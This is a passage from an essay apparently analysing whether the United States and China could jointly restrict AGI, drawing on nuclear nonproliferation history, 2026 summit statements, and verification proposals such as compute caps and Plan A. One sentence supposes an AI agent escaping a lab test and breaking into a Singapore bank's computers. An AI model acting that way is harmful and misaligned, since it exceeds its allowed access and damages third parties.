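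Similar second-best deals may be possible for AI. If a third country acquired AGI despite a restriction, Washington and Beijing could try to persuade it not to publish the weights or sell copies, so that they would have to contain one new holder rather than face hundreds.

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in the same collection, doubts that disobedient allies were the main reason for the collusion. He thinks the superpowers changed course because each could now destroy the other, so both needed to stabilise Europe and, above all, keep West Germany from getting the bomb. If Nuti is right, near-equality between the United States and China might be enough to bring them together, whereas Coe and Vaynman's account suggests the two might first have to see their own partners misuse AGI or become unmanageable once they have it. The Cold War powers had two decades to learn this about their allies, but AGI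 might spread to mid-sized states within a few years.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think nuclear-style controls would not work for AI. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and they see no AI equivalent. Chips come closest, because the most advanced ones depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can substitute for hardware.

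The nuclear input may have been less scarce than this argument implies. Many countries mine uranium, and the hard part is enriching it, which takes industrial skill, as chipmaking does. That skill also leaked when the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them to build a bomb. The nonproliferation regime still slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so restricting an input can work even if control is imperfect. A more serious difference is that a country that stole an AGI's weights could make as many copies as its chips could run, whereas stolen enriched uranium can't be copied.

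Inspectors also have to be able to find the facilities. A frontier data centre uses as much power as a city, so the two governments could probably notice a third country building one, but a cluster for running a stolen model could fit in an ordinary building. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI and microbiology will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology partly because they lack a large physical footprint. Nuclear inspections were also fairly safe for the host country, since a visit to a power plant revealed little about its conventional forces, whereas an AI inspection might expose military and commercial secrets.

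The United States still has the kind of leverage over allies that it used on South Korea, because the countries that host much of the chip industry depend on American protection. China has no equivalent of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, and has fewer partners it could order to stop. But it does have power over its own companies, which publish most of the best open-weight models. It might therefore make sense for Washington to restrain foreign governments and for Beijing to restrain Chinese labs. Beijing would bear much of the commercial cost, so it would presumably want something in return.

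Persuading other countries to forgo AGI would take large rewards and sanctions because AI is useful for so many things. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI could affect nearly every industry. Verdier's condition would therefore need another term, *e*, for the income and independence a country gains from having its own AGI instead of renting another country's. The reward and sanction would then have to be worth at least *z* + *e* − *c*. If *z* and *e* are both 3 and *c* is 5, a country needs only 1 to stay out of the race. If better algorithms halve the cost of building AGI, it needs 3.5. The required reward and sanction would therefore keep growing unless the two powers kept making chips harder to get or shared access more attractive.

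Horowitz and Kahn also object that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This gradual rise makes it hard to decide which models a treaty should cover. But it also makes exclusion easier to accept, because a country can still use last year's AI in its hospitals and factories, whereas an almost finished bomb is useless. Some kinds of misuse may still have a threshold. Once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a better model adds less to the danger.

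They recommend building on institutions that already manage widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" would take time away from this. Their advice suits ordinary AI, whose spread nobody is likely to prevent, but safety standards don't bind a group that wants to cause harm. They accept that export controls can keep competitors behind for a time, and a year or two might be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences. They also allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case the nuclear comparison would fit better.

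### Proposals for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, borrows most directly from the nuclear regime. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium, tracking each one and keeping it from smugglers. Exporters would need licences, officials would check that buyers still had their chips, and the chips could carry features that confirmed their location. Labs would protect their weights from theft and build models that refuse dangerous requests. These measures target "rogue actors", such as terrorists, rather than every state outside the two superpowers. This makes the proposal much easier to win support for than a two-power monopoly, but it does not settle what to do about a respectable government that wants its own AGI and might not guard it well.

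Kyle Chan's proposals at Brookings would require still less. Washington and Beijing would agree on common limits on the help models may give with hacking, chemistry and biology, so that criminals couldn't switch to the more permissive country's models. They would share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including examples of their requests, and set up a hotline to check quickly who was behind an attack. Chan notes that the two governments have already cooperated to a limited degree against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. O'Hanlon thinks these ideas make sense but doubts that they are enough while the great powers use the same technologies against each other. Common limits would also do little to prevent misuse of open models.

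Other proposals offer technology in return for restraint, as Atoms for Peace did. *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* notes that some of them draw explicitly on Eisenhower's framework. In Stafford and Trager's mathematical model of such an exchange, a leading country shares some of its discoveries with a country that is behind, which agrees in return not to pursue the most dangerous kind of research.

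They find that sharing knowledge can work where money would fail. If the leader made regular payments, it would have no reason to continue once the other country could no longer catch up. The other country would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the other country could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the recipient close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement. The deal can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

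When reaching AGI first and making smaller advances are both highly valuable, a country that is behind can force the leader to bargain only if it is close. European developers might be that close. Most countries aren't, so by this logic the leaders would have little reason to offer them anything to prevent a race. They might still get an offer because they could buy smuggled chips or shelter a group that had bought them.

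Paid access is safest for the suppliers, but it doesn't preserve the customer's ability to resume the race. Sharing methods would, but it would also bring the customer closer to its own AGI. The nuclear bargain had the same flaw. Fuhrmann cites a finding that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. That doesn't prove the aid was the cause, since governments that wanted a bomb had a reason to seek aid.

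Jane Vaynman, Coe's co-author on the nuclear study, doubts that two-power collusion would be enough for AI. Writing with Tristan Volpe in Kreps and colleagues' collection, she argues that too many states have significant capabilities and private companies matter too much. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set rules for members and stricter ones for outsiders. It would mainly aim to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and audit one another. Anyone who wanted the members' military AI or protection would have to follow the same standards.

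Vaynman and Volpe think companies might join the cartel out of self-interest. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are large customers for AI and could refuse to buy from companies outside the cartel. This gives firms like OpenAI and Moonshot a reason to cooperate, although a developer with mostly private customers would have less to lose.

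The cartel would not necessarily reduce the number of AGIs. Inspectors could use a watermark to identify military systems, but a terrorist group would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no country would gain a massive advantage by reaching AGI first and that any secret lead would be short. They admit that members would have too much reason to cheat if those assumptions were wrong. Still, their idea of bringing companies and other governments into the arrangement is useful because the two powers alone can't control the whole supply chain.

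### Why rivalry spreads AI

A country that exports AI gains customers, allies and some influence over the buyer's economy. If it refuses to sell, its rival may sell instead. The United States and China therefore have a reason to spread AI even if both would be safer keeping it scarce.

Suppose supplying a third country with AGI brings 5 points of influence, which the two powers split if both supply it. Once that country has AGI, the added danger takes 4 points from each power, whoever the supplier was. A power that exports alone gains 1 point, while its rival loses 4. If both export, each loses 1.5. Each power does better by exporting, whatever the other does, so both export and end up worse off than if both had refused.

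The nuclear powers faced a similar temptation, as their rivalry over Atoms for Peace shows. They escaped it partly because allies with their own bombs depended on them less, so exporting the technology brought less influence. In the example, if the influence is worth only 3, a power that exports alone loses 1, and refusing makes sense as long as its rival also refuses. The superpowers could also keep competing to sell reactors while withholding enrichment plants, because a customer could use a reactor without being able to make fuel for a bomb. With AI, the same model that designs medicines for a customer may also be able to help that customer make weapons.

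How much an AI export makes the buyer dependent varies with what the exporter hands over. A supplier that rents out a model keeps lasting influence over the buyer, who never possesses the model itself. China has less influence over the users of its openly released models, because they can keep those models after a quarrel with Beijing, but it still benefits when foreign engineers build on them. If Beijing concluded that releasing an AGI openly would empower people it couldn't influence, it might stop such releases for the same reason that the superpowers stopped helping their allies develop nuclear weapons.

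It might also reach that conclusion too late. Moscow could withdraw its experts from China's bomb programme when it changed its mind, but nobody can recall published weights. Washington and Beijing would have to agree to stop publishing them before the first release of an AGI, while each still had some hope of winning users that way.

### How excluded countries might respond

Europe would probably resist a monopoly but settle for a share in it. European countries depend on American protection, and the United States could threaten to withhold chips. But the United States also needs the Netherlands to keep restricting exports of chipmaking machines, so it couldn't simply dictate terms. European governments might ask for guaranteed access, a say in the rules and AGI running in data centres on their own soil. They could help to enforce a restriction without accepting that it is fair, much as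 France did when it helped to found the suppliers' group in 1975 but refused to join the NPT until 1992.

India has more reason to hold out. The NPT recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, a division India has always objected to. India never signed the treaty, and after testing a bomb it spent decades under restrictions on nuclear trade. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave it an exemption anyway. Indian leaders could reasonably conclude that a large country will eventually get better terms if it refuses for long enough. An AI treaty that reserved AGI for the countries that had it by a certain date would create the same kind of division. Offering India membership early might be easier than going through another 30-year dispute.

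The Gulf states have money and energy but no advanced chip industry, so they are attractive customers but vulnerable to a cut-off in chip supplies. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build one of the world's largest AI campuses in Abu Dhabi. Governments in the region would probably accept AGI that ran locally under American control if they could use it freely. If Washington demanded too much, they could turn to China, and letting both suppliers know this would give them bargaining power. A joint American and Chinese restriction would take that power away, so they might oppose it even if they did not want to build AGI themselves.

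Russia, which helped run the nuclear cartel, would be the hardest country to exclude from an AI one. It has skilled hackers and a large nuclear arsenal, so it could resort to theft or military threats. China would have to pressure a partner it needs against the United States, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is already eroding cooperation on nuclear weapons. The original cartel invited in countries it couldn't stop, such as France and China. If Washington and Beijing invited Russia in, Europe and India would demand equal treatment, and the two-power monopoly would soon have at least five members.

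## What Washington and Beijing have done so far

The United States and China have no AI agreement comparable to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union had by 1968. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The only AI measures both governments have put in writing this year are a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Most of what the public has heard beyond that comes from one American official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

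### Whether the two are after the same thing

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the United States is "obsessed" with reaching AGI first, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. These companies also compete with one another, so they would probably spend much of that money even if China had no AI industry.

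Chinese officials talk about AI differently. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. American Affairs describes this as treating AI like electricity and calls it perhaps the most influential view of AI in China. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that China's leadership, in a five-year plan that gives AI a central place, urges the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. That language implies a contest, but China could win it with better robots and factories without ever building AGI.

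CNAS considered four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concluded that the country's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. This is probably accurate, given that China has dozens of AI companies and several levels of government.

China appears to be racing too. Many heads of Chinese AI companies talk openly about pursuing AGI, according to High Capacity, Chan's newsletter. One of them is DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whom Xi met in 2025. Some Chinese researchers doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, but they think the best path to it is *embodied AI*, meaning systems such as robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world.

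China's aims are harder to judge because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. High Capacity finds that a policy document from Beijing's city government uses the term for ordinary support for computing power, data and models. But a lab that wants AGI can use that support too. China's lower spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition either, because its companies can't buy all the chips they want.

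*China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described a Chinese "push toward AGI". CSET warned that agreements based on trust would be worthless unless outsiders could read China's scientific literature.

China's stated goals may also matter less than they seem. AGI would be an extremely useful general-purpose technology, so a government that wants the best AI for its factories and hospitals will want AGI as soon as someone shows it works.

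Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the story of a race to AGI is mostly American. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives this some support. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House's science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Key officials became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release.

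On this timeline, Washington began holding back China's AI industry before the current boom, and some of the people responsible came from the centre that had studied China's push toward AGI. The belief that the two countries are racing may have started with a small group, but that doesn't make it false. Four years of export controls have also given Beijing its own reasons to compete.

At a January 2026 panel, experts cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The evidence supports them. American labs are pursuing AGI with their government's encouragement. Some Chinese labs are pursuing it too, but their government seems to care more about AI that is useful, widely adopted and independent of American suppliers.

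This difference would make a joint restriction harder to agree on. Officials who think of AI as something like electricity would see keeping the best of it from other countries as more like an economic embargo than nonproliferation. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times. Beijing would have to explain to those partners why it was now helping Washington exclude them.

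### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Fudan University traces the official dialogue on AI to the summit between Joe Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in May 2024. According to a White House account published in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed at another meeting "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

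That sentence covers the decision to launch but not the information a president would base it on. A president could keep full control over the weapons and still launch them because an AI system had mistaken a satellite glitch for an attack. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations and support for commanders among the military uses of AI, and the statement limits none of these. It also gives neither country a way to check what the other has done.

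The delegations did not meet again for two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls this a freeze on direct engagement between the two countries on AI safety, which the Beijing summit promised to end.

### What Bessent promised in Beijing

The clearest official statement about keeping AI from non-state actors came on 14 May 2026, when Bessent said in a recorded CNBC interview during the Beijing summit that the two sides would discuss best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Lawder, writing for Reuters, described the plan as a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

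The two versions differ in ways that would matter in an agreement. Semafor's quote doesn't include the word "bad", but OpenAI and Moonshot are also non-state actors, so Bessent presumably meant what Reuters wrote. Getting a model is also different from exploiting one. A company might only need to monitor its users and block dangerous requests to stop criminals from exploiting its model, but both governments would have to end the open release of powerful models to stop criminals from getting one at all.

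According to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*, Bessent said Washington would use "US best practices, US values" to decide what to do and then "roll those out to the world". That would not be an equal partnership, and Beijing seems very unlikely to sign a document with that wording.

The official texts from May include none of this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. He said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance for the benefit of the international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental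 dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention non-state actors or a protocol.

Both governments confirmed in May that they would talk, but only the American side said the talks were about keeping AI models from others. The summit also left the dispute over chips open. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford University's DigiChina project named semiconductors among the issues to watch.

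Members of Congress disagreed about the planned talks, but not along party lines. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported them and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Among Democrats, Andy Kim was open to the idea but wanted details, while Richard Blumenthal doubted that China could be trusted and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so these divisions could prevent one even if both presidents wanted it.

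### The September dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Associated Press, *Bessent*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

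The discussion was part of wider trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Finance and trade officials can offer economic concessions in return for cooperation on AI, which might help them reach a deal. But they don't command either country's armed forces, and the US Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury, administers the chip controls.

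Trump and Xi approved the idea later that week, and each government published its own list of what they had agreed on. The table compares the passages on AI. The American wording comes from Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
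|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

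The texts match on almost everything except the name of the technology. Berkowitz reports that the White House claimed both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The American term therefore doesn't mean the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense, or even AGI.

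Both texts also leave out details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz notes it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese lab escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a bank in Singapore. Beijing might consider this a matter for the lab and the bank, while Washington might want to know at once which model was responsible and whether anyone had copied it.

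China's separate account of the leaders' meeting included a broader aim, that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", in the wording Lonergan quotes. This is the closest either government has come in writing to what Bessent promised in May. But the statement includes no measures and doesn't specify whose misuse the countries would prevent, so an American official could take it to mean misuse by hackers while a Chinese official took it to mean misuse by the Pentagon.

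The Chinese list of outcomes ends with an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This promise is unrelated to AI but might do more to prevent an accidental war.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations again before the third meeting, saying in a speech on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help with a joint restriction, because the two governments can't keep dangerous models from others unless they agree on how to recognise them.

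Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed to keep humans "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account doesn't confirm it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the leaders. It doesn't mention military AI, the AI Dialogue due that month, or the testing of models.

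*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer starts an operation in the morning and leaves a thousand drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day. The word "major" also leaves room for each military to interpret the understanding for itself.

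*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders again left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened those controls to include overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent hoped China would help keep dangerous models away from criminals, and he saw no conflict between competing with China and agreeing to keep humans in military decisions. But in the same interview he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

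### Confidence-building, restraint or restriction

Lonergan distinguishes arms control from *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make their actions less opaque, so that a misunderstanding or accident is less likely to lead to war. She places the September agreement in this category because it would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and nobody could verify or enforce it.

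Mutual restraint would be a form of arms control. Joint restriction doesn't fit neatly into either of Lonergan's categories because it can leave the United States and China free to compete.

| Step | Who has confirmed it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2024 | Both governments | Promise about use, with no limit on development |
| Protocol on non-state actors, May 2026 | American officials | Proposed joint restriction |
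| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, in writing | Confidence-building |
| Preventing "misuse and abuse", September 2026 | China, in writing | Possible joint restriction, with no measures attached |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | American officials, as an expectation | Confidence-building |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | American officials | Promise about use, with no limit on development |

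The two promises about use are the hardest to classify. They would restrain each country's armed forces if both countries kept them, but there is no way to check compliance. Their main effect is to let each side know what to expect from the other, so they work more like confidence-building measures than arms control.

None of the steps so far is a mutual limit on AI development. Two of them point towards joint restriction, but Bessent described one on television and the other is part of a sentence in a Chinese summary. Neither has yet required a lab to secure its model weights or a chip company to refuse a customer.

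The talks could still be useful, because officials who already talk to each other can work out an agreement faster when their leaders decide they need one. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, five years before they finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both kept building warheads throughout. But the hotline didn't cause the treaty, and most pairs of countries that talk regularly never form a cartel.

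### What Washington has restricted by itself

The US government has done much more on its own to restrict access to AI than it has done with China. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department issued its export control order on Mythos and Fable the same month, and Anthropic could not restore the two models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

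A joint restriction would require Beijing to have similar control over Chinese models. Both governments would also need a more precise tool than the June export order, which affected friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

That order excluded China, and Washington's chip controls and complaints about distillation are aimed at China too. To make China a partner in a joint restriction, Washington would have to accept it as a permanent holder of AGI, which no American official has publicly offered to do.

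Beijing has not similarly tried to restrict the spread of its own companies' models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than six weeks after China's statement about jointly preventing misuse. Delaying that release would have been an obvious way for Beijing to show Washington that it was serious about non-state actors.

### If AGI were close

The dialogue and the incident channel are weak evidence about whether Washington and Beijing would race or cooperate if they thought AGI was a year away, because they would want to be able to warn each other about accidents in either case.

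Their choices when safety conflicted with competition are more informative. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as a summit, and China allowed the public release of its best open model. So far, neither government has given up anything of commercial or military value to help the other keep AI out of dangerous hands. But neither has faced an AI disaster or a rival on the verge of AGI, and fear might change their priorities quickly.

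Each side also seems to think that the other needs the talks more. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the advantage. If both governments believe this, each will wait for the other to concede first. A sudden American breakthrough could end the standoff by making the American lead obvious, but it would also give Beijing its strongest reason yet to speed up its own work or steal the technology.

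American experts are planning for both cooperation and a race. CNAS recommends that Washington create diplomatic channels with China to discuss, among other things, the possible arrival of AGI. It also recommends an exercise to test how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. These recommendations are consistent, since a careful government prepares for talks to fail. But Chinese officials can read them, and might reasonably wonder which ones Washington would follow when AGI was close.

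If AGI arrived in the next year or two, the two countries would most likely keep racing while using the incident channel and sharing some information about criminals and terrorists. For a real joint restriction, each would have to make at least one sacrifice. Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that American testers had found dangerous, or Washington could let Chinese banks and hospitals use a model like Mythos to repair their software. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026, and either decision would be better evidence of their intentions than another promise to keep humans in control.

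## Whether an agreement between the two could be checked and kept

Any agreement that went beyond the promises made so far would need checking, and mutual restraint would need more than a joint restriction. Under a joint restriction, each country would have to know that the other was keeping chips and model weights away from third parties. Mutual restraint would also require each to know what the other was training, including in data centres it was trying to hide.

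### What inspectors would have to see

Chips are the easiest thing to count. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so inspectors could record new ones as they left the factory. Chips already in use are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments find these by combining sales records, electricity use, informants and spying.

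Inspectors at a data centre would need to confirm that the chips were still there and find out what they were being used for. An agreement would probably let the owner run an existing model for customers but not train a much stronger one, so inspectors would have to tell these two uses apart. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant chips will eventually report how they are being used, but at first inspectors would need constant physical access to the machines.

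Research is the hardest activity to detect. Better training methods would slowly undermine an agreement that limited only computing power, and developing them may take very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

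Inspectors could instead watch the people with the skills to advance frontier AI, who number perhaps in the tens of thousands, few enough to interview. Of the 28 methods Scher lists, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies look most useful for detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for the informant's family. Inspectors could also review the code used in large training runs for unfamiliar methods that a secret laboratory might have developed.

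Checking an agreement gets harder as AI takes over AI research. A secret project now needs hundreds of experts, any of whom might reveal it, but it would then need only chips and a capable model. An agreement reached before AGI would therefore be much easier to check than one reached afterward.

### Checking without exposing secrets

In 2020 Coe and Vaynman, who also studied the superpowers' nuclear collusion, argued that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can threaten a country's security. If inspectors see very little, a government can cheat. If they see enough to rule out cheating, its rival may also learn what to copy or attack, and sometimes no level of inspection avoids both problems.

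Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into a "dead zone" where inspections thorough enough to check an agreement would nearly always reveal too much else. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would have to look inside a system to judge it, and AI is used so widely across the economy and the armed forces that doing so would expose a great deal of unrelated information. Warships and airliners are much easier to check because anyone can tell a warship from a civilian ship or an airliner from a military plane. Commercial drones are harder to classify, since soldiers quickly turned them into weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate would be "fundamentally flawed".

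Their argument is strongest against rules on military AI. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. But they would still have to visit buildings that might hold military data and a company's most valuable code, so the risk of exposing secrets would remain.

Engineers are trying to let inspectors learn one fact and nothing else. For example, an AI could read a company's code and report only whether it contained a banned training method. Inspectors would never see the code, but both governments would have to trust that the reviewing AI was competent and that nobody had tampered with it. Heim and four co-authors (2025) set out detailed methods for overseeing AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips while keeping the projects' contents confidential. They conclude that states could eventually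 use these methods to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that serious research problems remain.

These methods make the dead zone look less permanent than Vaynman and Volpe suggest, at least for large projects. But they are not ready. By one estimate, a system that could monitor data centres would take a year or two of work. The two governments could begin that work before they agree on any limits. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

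### Two designs for an agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site.

These limits work together, since at the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban. But better methods would reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. Even if that amount fell only threefold each year, the slow end of the range given earlier, a legal run of 10²⁴ calculations would after four years achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today, more than the estimate for GPT-5. Scher and colleagues therefore also want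 to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would allow much more progress. The group was known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do. As Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the chip supply, find the chips already in use and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and pace. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), this might spread over a decade what could otherwise happen in a single year.

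In the scenario, the two countries sign an agreement in 2029 and pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, so the plan deliberately goes as far as AGI. They spend the next five years making sure more powerful systems would be safe. Alexander says China might accept because it shares American fears and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would suit it.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
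|---|---|---|
| **Main limit** | Cap on training computation, plus a ban on some research | Shared ceiling on capabilities that rises over time |
| **AGI** | Stops development before AI can automate AI research | Allows AI as good as top human experts, then pauses |
| **Who decides** | Council of the United States and China, which may add members | The United States and China |
| **Other countries** | Members can use AI under supervision; outsiders get no AI chips | Observers accept the rules in return for AI access, local data centres and a share of the wealth |
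| **Length** | Until development is safe, potentially decades | About a decade, with superintelligence in 2040 |

At first, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would probably do more to preserve America's lead than to reduce it, although they say it would give up that lead. American companies could keep running the models they had already trained, and other members would find it very hard to catch up. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much computation as the cap allows, so a country without its own frontier model would depend on someone else's. Non-members would be even worse off because they could not legally buy AI chips.

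Plan A makes it easier to catch up, because the leaders must wait at the ceiling while others approach it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes spreading the technology's power widely as one of the plan's aims. But observers would mostly use AI in data centres that the two powers had helped to license and inspect, so few would become holders in their own right. Alexander thinks their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country acting alone can do much with AI. That seems too confident, since a well-organised mid-sized state might be only a few years behind.

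Undetected chips may be Plan A's weakest point. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project hiding the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If China had a million chips and hid 1.5 per cent of them, it would have 15,000 for a secret project. Even with no improvement in methods, those chips could train an AGI in about 32 months if it took as much computation as the earlier example assumed. Secretly training an AGI would break the agreement even if it didn't give China a decisive advantage.

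*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what chips were doing but has no real procedure for making decisions. The two powers would need one if they disagreed about whether a new model was safe enough to raise the ceiling. The other draft names a council, but a council with two members can easily deadlock.

### How long a pause could hold

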